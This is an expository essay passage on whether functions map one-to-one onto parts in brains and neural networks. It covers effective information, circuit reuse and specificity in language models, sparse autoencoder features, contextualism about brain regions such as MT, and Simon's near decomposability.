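Determinism is low when one state can lead to several others, and degeneracy is high when several states lead to the same ones. This is another narrow use of "degeneracy", which here doesn't require the states to differ in structure. The measure applies to states of a whole system, not to parts and their functions, but the question about grouping is the same.

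Suppose a system has four states, which follow one another with these probabilities:

| Current state | Next is 1 | Next is 2 | Next is 3 | Next is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After state 1, 2 or 3 there is 1 bit of uncertainty about what comes next, and after state 4 there is none. The average is 0.75 bits, so determinism is 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 bits. Over all the trials, states 1 and 2 each come next three eighths of the time and state 4 a quarter of the time. The entropy of the next state is therefore 1.56 bits, and degeneracy is 2 − 1.56 = 0.44 bits. Effective information is determinism minus degeneracy, 1.25 − 0.44 = 0.81 bits.

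Now let states 1, 2 and 3 count as a single state, A, and call the remaining state B. A always leads to A, and B always leads to B. The mapping from causes to effects is one-to-one, and effective information rises to 1 bit:

| Description | Determinism | Degeneracy | Effective information | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate states | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 41% |
| States 1, 2 and 3 grouped | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
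| States 1 and 4 grouped, 2 and 3 grouped | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5% |

The last column divides effective information by log₂ N, because a system with more states can have more of it. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* recommends this when two descriptions differ greatly in size. The last row shows that a bad grouping can destroy almost all the information. *Quantifying emergent complexity* points out that most possible groupings are bad, just as most random groupings of a computer's logic gates would be. The number of possible groupings also grows quickly with the number of states, from 15 for four states to 115,975 for ten.

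The main criticism is that the extra information comes from a change in the experiment. Grouping can never increase the mutual information in a fixed set of observations, yet here effective information rose by 0.19 bits. With four states, the experimenter put the system into state 1, 2 or 3 on three quarters of the trials, but with two states, the experimenter chose A on only half of them. If the experimenter still chooses A three quarters of the time, the grouped description scores 0.81 bits, the same as the four-state description did. And if the experimenter sets state 4 half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time, the four-state description scores 1 bit. The coarse description therefore scores higher only because the measure assigns equal probability to all the states in each list.

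*Consilience in Causation* answers part of this criticism. It tried a range of causal measures and several ways of choosing the interventions, and with every measure it found cases in which a coarse description did better than a fine one, so the effect is not peculiar to one formula. In the example, though, the size of the gain depends entirely on the choice of interventions, while A leads only to A and B only to B whichever interventions are chosen. This second result is more useful for localisation because it shows that a mapping can be one-to-one at one scale and many-to-many at another, with both descriptions true.

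### Components recur but neurons are selective

Two tasks that share an MLP block in a language model might use different neurons within it, so an obvious remedy is to use smaller parts. Li and Subramani compared the two sizes of unit in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with up to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about object colours, and easy and hard sets of science questions.

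They asked whether a circuit is consistent (the same units recur across examples of a task) and specific (it matters more for its own task than for others). For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every unit and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the units kept in at least half of the examples. Reuse is the average share of an example's top units that belong to the task's circuit. If 27 of an example's 30 top units are in the circuit, reuse for that example is 90%.

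Specificity was measured by setting all the units in a circuit to zero and recording how much accuracy fell. The specificity gap is the fall when a task loses its own circuit, minus the average fall when it loses another task's circuit. If accuracy on addition falls 60 points without its own circuit and an average of 35 without another task's circuit, the gap is 25 points.

Testing hundreds of thousands of neurons one by one would take too long, so Li and Subramani estimated their importance with two shortcuts. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) multiplies the difference in a unit's activation between two inputs by how sensitive the right answer's score is to that activation. Relevance patching (RelP) does the same but calculates the sensitivity differently.

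| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Components were consistent but not specific, while neurons showed the reverse. This pattern held when Li and Subramani replaced activations with averages instead of zeros, with EAP-IG gaps of 1.6 points for components and 36.1 points for neurons.

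Part of the result for components follows from the size of the circuits. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so the top 10% contains about 24. For every task, on average at least 20 of these were MLP blocks, and the model has only 26 MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22, whatever the tasks are. Removing nearly all the blocks would also probably ruin any task, which leaves little room for a specificity gap.

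The Llama and Qwen models are better evidence, because their circuits did not have to overlap so much. The circuits of two tasks still shared 45 to 49% of their combined components on average, compared with about 5% for random sets of that size, and the EAP-IG gaps ranged from −0.6 to 2.7 points. Li and Subramani also removed only the components that were in one task's circuit but not in another's. This mostly damaged other tasks as much as the task whose circuit contained the components. The exception was addition, where removing the exclusive components eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition but only 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks.

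In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks shared a set of components, including three attention heads. One head sent 7.9 times more attention to the marker at the start of the text than to the body of the prompt. The other two attended to the words relevant to each task. This looks like one operation that many tasks reuse, but the case study is small, and Li and Subramani did not analyse the shared MLP blocks.

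The low reuse of neurons is harder to interpret. The model may solve different examples of a task in different ways, or the examples may differ in content. A neuron that matters when the answer is "Frodo" need not matter when it is "Mary", even if the model finds both names by the same steps. Reuse can also change during training. In OLMo-2-1B, it peaked within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined.

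The two scoring methods gave the same general pattern but selected largely different units for each circuit. For the same task, their component circuits overlapped by only 0.23 and their neuron circuits by 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. EAP-IG's component circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, by 0.56. Whether a component was included in a circuit therefore depended more on the scoring method than on the task. The measured importance of the circuits also varied by method. Removing an EAP-IG component circuit eliminated 56% more of the model's normal accuracy than removing random components of the same types, but for RelP the difference was only 11%. Anyone explaining how a model adds numbers should therefore hesitate to rely on a list of components from one method.

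### How sparse autoencoders look for units with one meaning

Neurons may be the wrong small units, because superposition spreads features over many neurons at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the features themselves. It is a separate network that researchers train on a model's activations, and Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe it with these equations:

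f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f(x))

Here x is the list of activations at one place in the model. The encoder turns x into a usually much longer list, f(x), whose entries are called latents. The function σ sets most of them to zero. The decoder gives each latent a direction and adds up the directions of the active latents, each scaled by the latent's strength, to produce x̂, a copy of x. Training makes the copy accurate, while a penalty, S, discourages using many latents at once. The number λ sets the penalty's weight.

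In the earlier example of superposition, an SAE with three latents could learn the three arrows that the two neurons stored. When only feature 2 was present, both neurons were active, but only one latent would be.

The results depend on how many latents the researchers allow. In feature splitting, one latent in a small SAE becomes several in a larger one. Leask and colleagues cite a latent for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, that split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text. This makes the mapping many-to-one if "recognising base64" counts as one function, but not if it counts as three.

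In feature absorption, a specific latent takes over some of a general latent's cases. Suppose one latent responds to words that begin with S. If the SAE has another latent for "snake", that latent can also encode the first letter, and the general latent may then fail to activate on "snake". The general latent's label would fit most examples but have hidden exceptions. A researcher who removed the general latent to erase information about the letter S would leave some of that information behind.

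The penalty on active latents encourages such arrangements. Suppose a model represents "blue" and "square" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and the penalty is the sum of the latents' strengths. If an SAE has separate latents for the two properties, the penalty for a blue square is 1 + 1 = 2. A single "blue square" latent pointing along the diagonal produces the same activations with a strength of 1.41, so the penalty is lower. With three colours and three shapes, a large SAE may therefore learn nine combinations, even though six latents, one for each colour and shape, would be enough.

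### No canonical set of features

Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find what Leask and colleagues call canonical units, which are unique, complete (no feature is missing) and atomic (no unit consists of simpler ones). Leask and colleagues tested for completeness by adding latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones, mostly SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 small. If a new latent makes the smaller SAE's reconstruction of the activations more accurate, that SAE lacked the information. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the SAE already had the information and now counts it twice.

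They found latents of both sorts. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close match in a smaller SAE with 768 latents. One of these 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". The larger SAE therefore did more than divide up the same features, and the smaller one was incomplete.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether latents are atomic by training a second sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the directions of 49,152 latents from a first SAE. The second SAE had only 2,304 latents and used about four to describe each original direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein down into latents for scientists, famous people, Germany and astronomy, among others. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right original latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

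This is good evidence that many latents have meaningful parts, but the second SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the Einstein latent may contain something that its parts leave out. The test also examined directions without intervening on the model, so GPT-2 may use "Einstein" as a single unit in later computation. Leask and colleagues conclude that making SAEs larger is unlikely to find canonical units, though they do not rule out that such units exist. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. A claim that one feature has one function should therefore specify the SAE that produced the feature.

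### Features instead of neurons

If polysemantic neurons were the reason that circuits vary between examples, circuits of SAE latents should be more consistent. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma 2 2B with an existing set of SAEs, which had about 16,000 latents for each of the model's 26 layers:

| Unit | Reuse | Average specificity gap (share of normal accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 91 to 100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
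| Neurons | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |
| SAE latents | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |

Latents were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. Most of the improvement in consistency came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%. Feature splitting does not seem to explain the low figures, because SAEs four times as large gave similar reuse on the three tasks Li and Subramani checked. The clear advantage of latents was that they made circuits smaller, with an average of 226 latents per circuit compared with 2,242 neurons.

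The SAEs also failed to account for between 6% and 53% of the variation in the activations, depending on the layer. Li and Subramani kept this remainder fixed when they removed latents, so they did not test any part of a circuit that lay in it.

The IOI task suggests why even good features might not recur. Removing the 256 latents common to most IOI sentences left accuracy at 100%. But when Li and Subramani removed the top latents for each sentence, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20 nats, making that name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the common latents represent the sentence pattern, while the latents that select the name differ from one sentence to the next. If so, no fixed list of features can explain how the model chooses the name. We would have to describe a role, such as carrying the name that occurs only once, and identify which features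 fill it in a given sentence.

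## Adding context and state variables to the unit of analysis

A component may seem to have several functions because it does different things in different circumstances. Researchers can then keep their list of components and add the circumstances to the claim, so that "component C does F" becomes "C in state S does F". S is a state variable, which describes the system's current condition, such as the level of a chemical, the task or the activity of the rest of the network. For Klein's truck piston, S would be whether the engine brake is on.

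Bressler and McIntosh (2007), in *The Role of Neural Context in Large-Scale Neurocognitive Network Operations*, distinguish situational context from neural context. Situational context is the environment and its demands. For example, a red light means "stop" to a driver but usually means nothing when seen in isolation. Neural context is the influence that other parts of the nervous system have on one part at a given moment. Situational context normally acts on a component through neural context, so an experimenter may be able to use either as S.

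### Area MT and the case for contextualism

In *Computational neuroscience and localized neural function*, Burnston (2016) uses "absolutism" for the view that each part of the brain has a single function in every context. Burnston instead defends contextualism, the view that functions have locations but what a region does can depend on what else is happening inside or outside the organism.

Burnston's main example is MT, a visual area that textbooks describe as representing motion. In a summary on the website iCog, Burnston reports that over 93% of MT cells also represent roughly how far away an object is. Their depth tuning is independent of their motion tuning, and many signal depth even when nothing is moving. Most also respond to the tilt and slant of surfaces. Dividing MT into a motion part and a depth part would not help, because so many of its cells represent depth. The same activity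 in MT could therefore signal motion, depth or a combination of the two.

Burnston would describe MT with an open-ended list that pairs each function with the contexts in which MT performs it. Such lists can still distinguish regions. The neighbouring area V4 also responds to motion, colour and depth, but in different contexts. For example, V4 but not MT can represent a bump that sticks out towards the viewer.

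An absolutist can reply that MT performs one computation on all these kinds of information. Burnston answers, first, that modellers have produced several good models of MT, each of which covers only some of what it does. Second, the computations general enough to cover everything MT does apply to virtually all brain areas, so they cannot distinguish MT from the rest. The label "sensorimotor integration" has the same problem. The first answer is weaker, since somebody may yet find a single model. Burnston allows for this, but argues that we would still need to know the context to explain what MT was doing on a given occasion.

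Critics of contextualism worry that an open-ended list of a brain region's functions predicts nothing about new contexts. Burnston proposes a default hypothesis that the region will do one of the things it already does elsewhere. An experiment can then show that it does so, that it contributes nothing, or that it does something new. Since these outcomes cover every possibility, an experiment can refute the default in a particular context but cannot count against contextualism in general.

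De Wit and Matheson, in *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience*, distinguish weak from strong contextualism. On the weak version, a region contributes to different behaviours but always performs the same computation, which is known as reuse. On the strong version, which they defend, the computation changes too. In one experiment they describe, people in a scanner watched videos while looking for either humans or vehicles, and the tuning of almost every region of cortex shifted towards whatever they were looking for. This shows that responses depend on the task, but not that the computation changes, because a region with a single operation, such as amplifying whatever the person is searching for, would show the same shift.

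De Wit and Matheson also argue that nobody can identify a region's one computation, because nobody has studied every behaviour and people will develop new ones. That is true, but it is equally true of any generalisation from a limited number of cases. It justifies leaving the list of a region's computations open, but gives us no reason to expect that a particular region will need a second entry.

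### Chemicals that change a circuit's rhythm

The clearest cases of "C in state S does F" come from the stomach circuits of crabs and lobsters, because experimenters can set S themselves by applying neuromodulators. These substances alter how neurons respond to their inputs. Flamm and Harris-Warrick (1986), in *Aminergic Modulation in Lobster Stomatogastric Ganglion*, applied dopamine, serotonin and octopamine separately to the circuit that produces the pyloric rhythm, and each produced a different version of the rhythm. The neurons and their wiring stayed the same, but modulators change the strength of synapses and the currents through ion channels.

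Here one circuit produces several rhythms because a chemical changes its settings, whereas in the lobster simulations many different settings of the circuit produced one rhythm. "This circuit produces the pyloric rhythm" is still correct, but we can't predict from it which version will occur unless we add the modulator.

Modulation can also change which circuit a neuron belongs to. Meyrand, Simmers and Moulins (1991), in *Construction of a pattern-generating circuit with neurons of different networks*, found that when certain modulatory neurons fire in a lobster, neurons from several separate circuits combine into a new one that drives swallowing. An explanation of swallowing therefore has to name both these neurons, which do other jobs at other times, and the signal that brings them together.

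According to Bressler and McIntosh, the same neurons in the sea slug *Aplysia* fire during quite different behaviours, which are distinguished by the pattern of activity across the whole network. Here S is the activity of many other neurons rather than a single chemical that an experimenter can add to a dish, so it is much harder to measure and almost impossible to hold constant.

### A region whose partners change

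The anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of each hemisphere, is a well-known human example. Westlin and colleagues describe an experiment in which similar activity there contributed to either attention or memory, depending on which other regions the region was functionally connected with during the task. Two regions are functionally connected when their signals rise and fall together, which does not require new fibres to grow.

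Bressler and McIntosh report a similar result for the prefrontal cortex. People matched either faces or locations while a scanner measured their blood flow. Average prefrontal activity was the same in both tasks, but in a statistical model of the influences between areas, the positive influence on the frontal lobe came from one area in the face task and from two others in the location task. Someone who compared only the amount of activity would have concluded that the prefrontal cortex did the same thing in both.

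Neither result shows that the region's own operation changed. A scanner averages over many neurons, so similar signals could come from different neurons. The region might also perform one operation and send the result to different places. Westlin and colleagues think the receiving neurons determine a signal's function. On their view, a neuron's impulses count as motor signals when they reach a motor neuron and as sensory signals when a branch of the same fibre carries them to a sensory neuron. But the sending neuron does the same thing in both cases, so its function is also the same if function means what a component contributes.

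An experiment on mice gives better evidence because it involved interfering with the brain. Burnston's *Mechanistic decomposition and reduction in complex, context-sensitive systems* (2022) describes a task in which a mouse had to compare two stimuli separated by a delay, then lick left if they matched and right if they did not. The mouse performed worse when a motor area involved in licking was disabled during the first stimulus or the delay, and longer interference made performance worse still. But the mouse did not need the area for a simpler task in which each stimulus always called for the same response. The area therefore does more than trigger licks, but whether it does so depends on the task.

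### Components that set the state

Michael Silberstein and colleagues argue that when context changes what the parts do, localisation fails and researchers have to explain the behaviour by the organisation of the whole system. Burnston replies that localisation fails only if nobody can find the mechanism that detects the context and reorganises the parts. Burnston imagines a ball falling through a board of pegs, with a lever that rearranges the pegs. The arrangement limits where the ball can go, but the lever explains the arrangement, and each bounce is an ordinary collision between the ball and a peg.

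Some experiments may have found signals that change how a component behaves in different contexts. In one, monkeys saw two objects in order and had to remember them. In different versions of the task, they either judged whether a second sequence matched the first or picked out the two objects in the right order. During the delay before the judgement, prefrontal cells selective for the second object were much more active than cells selective for the first. When the monkeys had to pick out the objects instead, the two groups were equally active. Other cells in the same area signalled which version the monkey was doing, and these seem to have influenced the object cells.

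In another experiment, monkeys watched moving dots and decided either between left and right or between up and down. An MT neuron that prefers motion up and to the left and one that prefers motion up and to the right support the same answer when the choice is between up and down, but opposite answers when it is between left and right. Their random fluctuations were more strongly correlated when they supported the same answer, so the task had changed how the two neurons worked together. The experimenters suggested that attention signals from the front of the brain might be responsible.

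If these interpretations are right, S is the output of another component, and researchers can localise that component too. "C in state S does F" then becomes part of an account of how the system switches between functions. Burnston accepts that these accounts are incomplete. The evidence in both monkey experiments is correlational, so an experimenter would still have to disable the cells that signal the task and check whether the object cells stop changing their behaviour.

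### Tasks and prompts as states

An artificial network receives its task as an input, so researchers know this part of its state exactly. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained recurrent networks on a set of short tasks like those neuroscientists give to animals, with one input specifying which task to do. The networks developed what Driscoll and colleagues call dynamical motifs, patterns of activity that each carry out a particular computation and recur in several tasks.

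One motif was a ring attractor, a closed loop of states in which the network can come to rest. The network stores a direction by settling at one point on the loop and staying there after the stimulus has gone. Different tasks that required remembering a direction used the same ring. When the units could have only positive activity, each motif depended on a cluster of units, and removing a cluster impaired performance on the tasks that needed its motif.

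These networks are an example of weak contextualism, because S selects which motif operates but each motif computes the same thing every time. They also suggest that when a component appears to change its function with the task, it may sometimes be the wrong unit of analysis, and a larger pattern containing it may have a stable function.

Language models can vary more, even within one task. Franco and colleagues (2026) traced circuits for individual IOI prompts in several language models, including GPT-2, and found that none of the models had a single circuit for the task, because the circuit depended on the sentence template. Prompts fell into families with similar circuits, and Franco and colleagues propose describing one representative circuit for each family. A circuit averaged over all the templates might not match what the model does on any of them, just as Marder's neuron with average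 conductances behaved unlike the neurons that were averaged. However, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different edges can work in the same way, so families with different circuits may still share a mechanism.

### How the extra variable changes the mapping

A state variable can enter the measures of one-to-many, H(F|C), and many-to-one, H(C|F), in two ways. One is to add it to the unit, so that "c1 in state s1" and "c1 in state s2" count as two different units. Then:

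H(F|C,S) ≤ H(F|C)

H(C,S|F) = H(C|F) + H(S|C,F)

The inequality means that adding S cannot make the mapping more one-to-many. Knowing the state as well as the component cannot make the function harder to predict on average, because one could always ignore the state. The equation splits the uncertainty in identifying a unit from its function into uncertainty about the component and uncertainty about its state once the component is known. The second term is never negative, so adding S either leaves the mapping as many-to-one as it was or makes it more so.

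The other way is to hold S fixed, which means asking which component performs the function within each state and averaging the answers:

H(C|F,S) ≤ H(C|F)

This cannot make the mapping more many-to-one on average, for the same reason as before. Researchers who add S to the unit have to identify both the component and the state, while those who hold S fixed take the state as given and look only for the component.

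Suppose that the system with 16 occasions can be in either of two states:

| | f1 | f2 | f3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 in s1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| c1 in s2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| c2 in s1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| c2 in s2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| c3 in s1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| c3 in s2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 12 | 16 |

Without the states, H(F|C) is 0.25 bits, as before. With the states, each row has only one function, so H(F|C,S) is zero.

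Only function f3 leaves any uncertainty about the unit. Even if the component is known, f3 does not determine the state, because each component performs f3 five times in one state and once in the other. A split of 5 to 1 has an entropy of 0.65 bits. Since f3 occurs on 12 of the 16 occasions, H(S|C,F) is 12/16 × 0.65 = 0.49 bits, and H(C,S|F) is 0.75 + 0.49 = 1.24 bits.

When the state is held fixed, c2 performs f3 five times out of six in s1, and c3 performs it five times out of six in s2. Each state again leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty about which component performs f3, so H(C|F,S) is 12/16 × 0.65 = 0.49 bits.

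| Treatment of the state | One-to-many (bits) | Many-to-one (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Added to the unit | 0 | 1.24 |
| Held fixed | 0 | 0.49 |

How much the state helps with the many-to-one problem depends on how closely it is tied to the choice of component. The next table changes only the way in which c2 and c3 divide f3 between the two states:

| Times c2 performs f3 in s1 and s2 | Times c3 performs f3 in s1 and s2 | Many-to-one, state added (bits) | Many-to-one, state held fixed (bits) |
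|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 0 | 0 and 6 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 5 and 1 | 1 and 5 | 1.24 | 0.49 |
| 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

A stroke patient who used one set of regions for speech before the stroke and another afterwards fits the top row, because we know which regions were at work once we know whether a recording comes from before or after the stroke. Two lobsters that produce the same rhythm with different synapses, under the same modulator, are like the case in the bottom row, because knowing the modulator does not help us tell which set of synapses produced the rhythm.

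The guarantee for a fixed state holds only on average. Suppose c2 always performs f3 in s1, c2 and c3 each perform it half the time in s2, and f3 occurs equally often in both states. Ignoring the state leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the component. Holding the state fixed leaves 0 bits in s1 and 1 bit in s2, an average of 0.5. Someone who studied the system only in s2 would find the mapping more many-to-one than someone who ignored the state.

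### Widening the unit to the whole system

Viola (2020), in *Beyond the Platonic Brain*, describes contextualism as a simple recipe of adding a context when structure is not enough to predict function, or function is not enough to predict structure. Viola would judge a context by how well function and context together predict structure, and how well structure and context together predict function. The uncertainty left in these predictions is H(C|F,S) and H(F|C,S). Adding S cannot increase either quantity, so no context variable can fail Viola's test on the data already collected.

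Suppose S is a useless variable, such as the date and time of each of the 16 occasions. Each occasion has its own value of S, so S combined with either the component or the function identifies the other. Both entropies are therefore zero, but S tells us nothing about the next occasion, which will have a new date and time. The only sign that S is useless is that adding it to the unit raises the many-to-one measure from 0.75 to 2.94 bits.

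Using the whole state of the system as S has the same defect. In a deterministic system, the complete state, including the current input, fixes what happens next, so H(F|S) is zero. Naming a component then adds no information, because S already includes every component, and the explanation no longer locates the function anywhere. In the two-state example, by contrast, the component still helps explain the function, because the state alone leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about it and knowing the component removes all of that uncertainty.

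Whole states also hardly ever recur, so a rule that applies only to one complete state will almost never apply again. A system of only 100 on-off units has about 10³⁰ states. If it had entered a million new states every second since the Big Bang, it would have visited less than a millionth of them. Brains have far more parts and also change with use. Westlin and colleagues point out that a second experience differs from the first because of learning and because the brain and body start in a different condition.

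In *Beyond networks, towards adaptive systems*, Pessoa (2024) argues that biological systems keep expanding the range of states they can be in, and that researchers generally cannot list all the relevant parts in advance. If so, the entropies have no fixed values, since they require complete lists of C, S and F. Researchers could still calculate them for a limited set of tasks over a limited period, which is all that most localisation claims need.

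The parts themselves may also depend on the state. Researchers often divide the brain into regions by grouping places whose activity rises and falls together. Constable (2026), in *Structure–function relationships across scales*, reports that the boundaries of these regions move when people change tasks, reliably enough that the boundaries alone can predict the task. Critics have suggested that a small local change might lead the grouping method to redraw the whole map. Constable answers that connections also change inside regions whose boundaries researchers hold fixed, and that these changes predict the task too. This is good evidence that the task affects which neurons act together. But if C changes whenever S does, "C in state S" no longer describes one component in several states, and researchers need another way to match regions between maps.

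Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a parallel result for artificial networks. It concerns maps from a network's activations to an algorithm's intermediate values, like those that Méloux and colleagues tested for XOR. Sutter and colleagues show that if the map can be any function at all, almost any algorithm can be matched to almost any network. Their proof has conditions:

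- The possible inputs can be put in a list, even if the list is infinite.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
- Every output remains reachable from every layer.
- The network has enough layers, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps.
- The network and the algorithm give the same answers on the task.

The second condition explains most of the result. If every input produces a different pattern of activations, those activations work like the date and time in the 16 occasions. An unrestricted map can use them to look up the input and supply whatever value the algorithm should have at that point, so the map does the computation and the network only has to keep the inputs distinct. Sutter and colleagues perfectly matched an IOI algorithm to language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

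Researchers usually avoid this by allowing only linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Contextualists must similarly choose how many states S should distinguish. The more states they distinguish, the better their account fits the existing data, but the less they can learn about the component from the fit.

### Choosing a context variable

A useful context variable should have few values. Ten yes-or-no conditions already give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give over a million, far more than anyone could test. Burnston's paper on MT acknowledges this practical difficulty and suggests using known functions to decide which contexts to try next. That may keep the search manageable, but it favours contexts that resemble those already studied. A variable with few values can also be checked repeatedly, because each value will recur.

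Researchers should also be able to measure S before they observe F. If "memory state" just means the state in which the cingulate contributes to memory, then "in the memory state, the cingulate contributes to memory" is true by definition. The cingulate result has a milder form of this problem, because the experimenters measured the region's connections during the tasks they wanted to explain. They could avoid it by measuring the connections in the first second of each trial and using them to predict what the region contributes later in that trial. The problem does not arise for a modulator in a dish, because the experimenter puts the modulator there.

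Even a variable that researchers can measure independently may change only what they call a region's function. Viola discusses a proposal by Muhammad Ali Khalidi for telling memory from imagination, which produce very similar brain activity. Khalidi would call an episode a memory if it matches something the person really experienced. That match depends on the person's past, and a region might make the same contribution in both cases.

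Finally, S should predict what a component will do in cases that played no part in choosing S. Viola reports that in blind people, several "visual" areas respond to spoken language and to arithmetic. Some people blind from birth also find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes, which activates areas close to the primary visual cortex. If S is whether someone has been blind from birth, it has two values, and researchers know which one applies before the scan. S also gives them reason to expect non-visual activity in the visual cortex of people they have never tested. However, researchers cannot tell from S which computation that cortex performs, so S only narrows the localisation.

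The families of IOI prompts would meet the same standard if researchers could assign a new sentence to a family from its wording alone, and then predict which heads the model will need. If they have to trace the sentence's circuit first to identify its family, the family only summarises circuits they have already traced.

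## Where one-to-one mappings do hold

Some parts of brains and artificial networks come close to having a single function that other parts cannot easily take over. Herbert Simon's idea of near decomposability helps explain when this should happen.

### Strong links within parts, weak links between them

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Simon describes a building with well-insulated walls between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles inside each room. Suppose there are two rooms with two cubicles each. Heat flows at rate a between cubicles in the same room and at rate b through the wall between rooms. If cubicle 2 shares a room with cubicle 1, and cubicle 3 is on the other side of the wall, the temperature of cubicle 1 changes like this:

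dT₁/dt = a(T₂ − T₁) + b(T₃ − T₁)

The other three cubicles follow the same rule. Let a be 1 per minute and b be 0.01. If someone warms cubicle 1 by 10 degrees and then turns the heater off, the equations give these rises in temperature:

| Time | Heated cubicle | Other cubicle in that room | Each cubicle in the other room |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| After 3 minutes | 4.87 | 4.84 | 0.15 |
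| After 2 hours | 2.73 | 2.73 | 2.27 |

For the first few minutes, we can predict each room's temperatures without considering the other. Over two hours, the other room matters, but only through its average temperature. If b were also 1, all four cubicles would be within 0.02 degrees of 2.5 after three minutes, and we could not study either room alone.

Near decomposability therefore supports intrinsicality, the tenet that a part's function does not depend on context. It does not guarantee a one-to-one mapping, because a part with few outside links could still do several jobs, and another part could do the same job. A one-to-one mapping is most likely when three further conditions hold:

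- The job mostly needs information that is available in one place.
- The job comes up often enough to justify machinery of its own. In the earlier example of superposition, giving features their own neurons caused less error only when each feature was present more than about 46% of the time.
- Extra connections or duplicate parts are costly.

Simon also gave a reason to expect near decomposability in evolved systems. In his example, two watchmakers build watches from 1,000 parts, and each time they add a part there is a 1% chance that an interruption makes the unfinished piece fall apart. A watchmaker who adds all 1,000 parts in one go succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. One who builds stable units of ten parts completes 90% of them and loses little when interrupted. Evolution may likewise have favoured organisms made of stable units. The argument doesn't apply to ordinary neural networks,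 because training adjusts all the weights together and an interruption doesn't undo earlier adjustments.

### Maps of the visual field

The primary visual cortex is the clearest example in the brain. It is retinotopic, meaning that neighbouring points on the retina send signals to neighbouring points on the cortex. A small injury there leaves a blind patch in the matching part of the visual field, which shows that the tissue is necessary for seeing at that location. A small electric current applied to the same tissue can make a person see a flash in that part of the visual field, so activity there can also produce an experience of light.

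The conditions predict this. To detect an edge at one point, the brain mainly needs information about the light around that point, so most of the connections can be short. Even Noble and colleagues, who reject localisation for much of the brain, expect more specialised circuits for basic sensory processes and give retinotopy as an example.

In the visual cortex, the one-to-one mapping is between places on the cortex and places in the visual field. A single patch of cortex responds to the orientation, colour and movement of whatever appears in its part of the visual field, so the mapping becomes one-to-many if we count those as separate functions. The mapping also depends on sight, since the same cortex helps blind people read Braille.

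### The fusiform face area

Nancy Kanwisher's case for specialised regions rests largely on the fusiform face area (FFA), a patch on the underside of the brain, usually on the right. Viola reviews the evidence. In 1997 Kanwisher and colleagues found that the FFA responded more to faces than to other objects or to scrambled faces. Its exact position varies between people, and anatomy alone doesn't reveal it, so averaging across brains could blur it into neighbouring regions. Kanwisher therefore recommends finding the FFA in each person, by looking for the patch that responds more to faces, before testing what else it does.

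Brain damage provides further evidence. Some people with prosopagnosia, an inability to recognise faces, can still recognise other objects, while other patients can recognise faces but not other objects. Prosopagnosia often follows damage to the FFA, but in some patients the FFA is intact and the damage is elsewhere. These cases show that recognising a face also needs other regions, but not that any of them can replace the FFA.

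Stimulation tests the area more directly. When surgeons passed a current through one patient's FFA, the patient saw illusory faces on top of ordinary objects but could still see the objects and the rest of the scene. This is hard to explain if the area only supplies something that all vision needs. However, the result comes from a single patient, and a current can also affect regions connected to the one it enters.

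One challenge came from James Haxby and colleagues, who in 2001 trained a classifier to tell what kind of object people were looking at from activity across a wide stretch of cortex. It was over 90% accurate, and excluding the areas that responded most to each category made it only slightly worse. They concluded that the brain represents faces in a distributed way. Kanwisher replies that a classifier can use information that the brain does not. This is true, but the FFA's own response to faces may equally be information that the brain does not use, so the lesions and the stimulation are stronger evidence than the scans.

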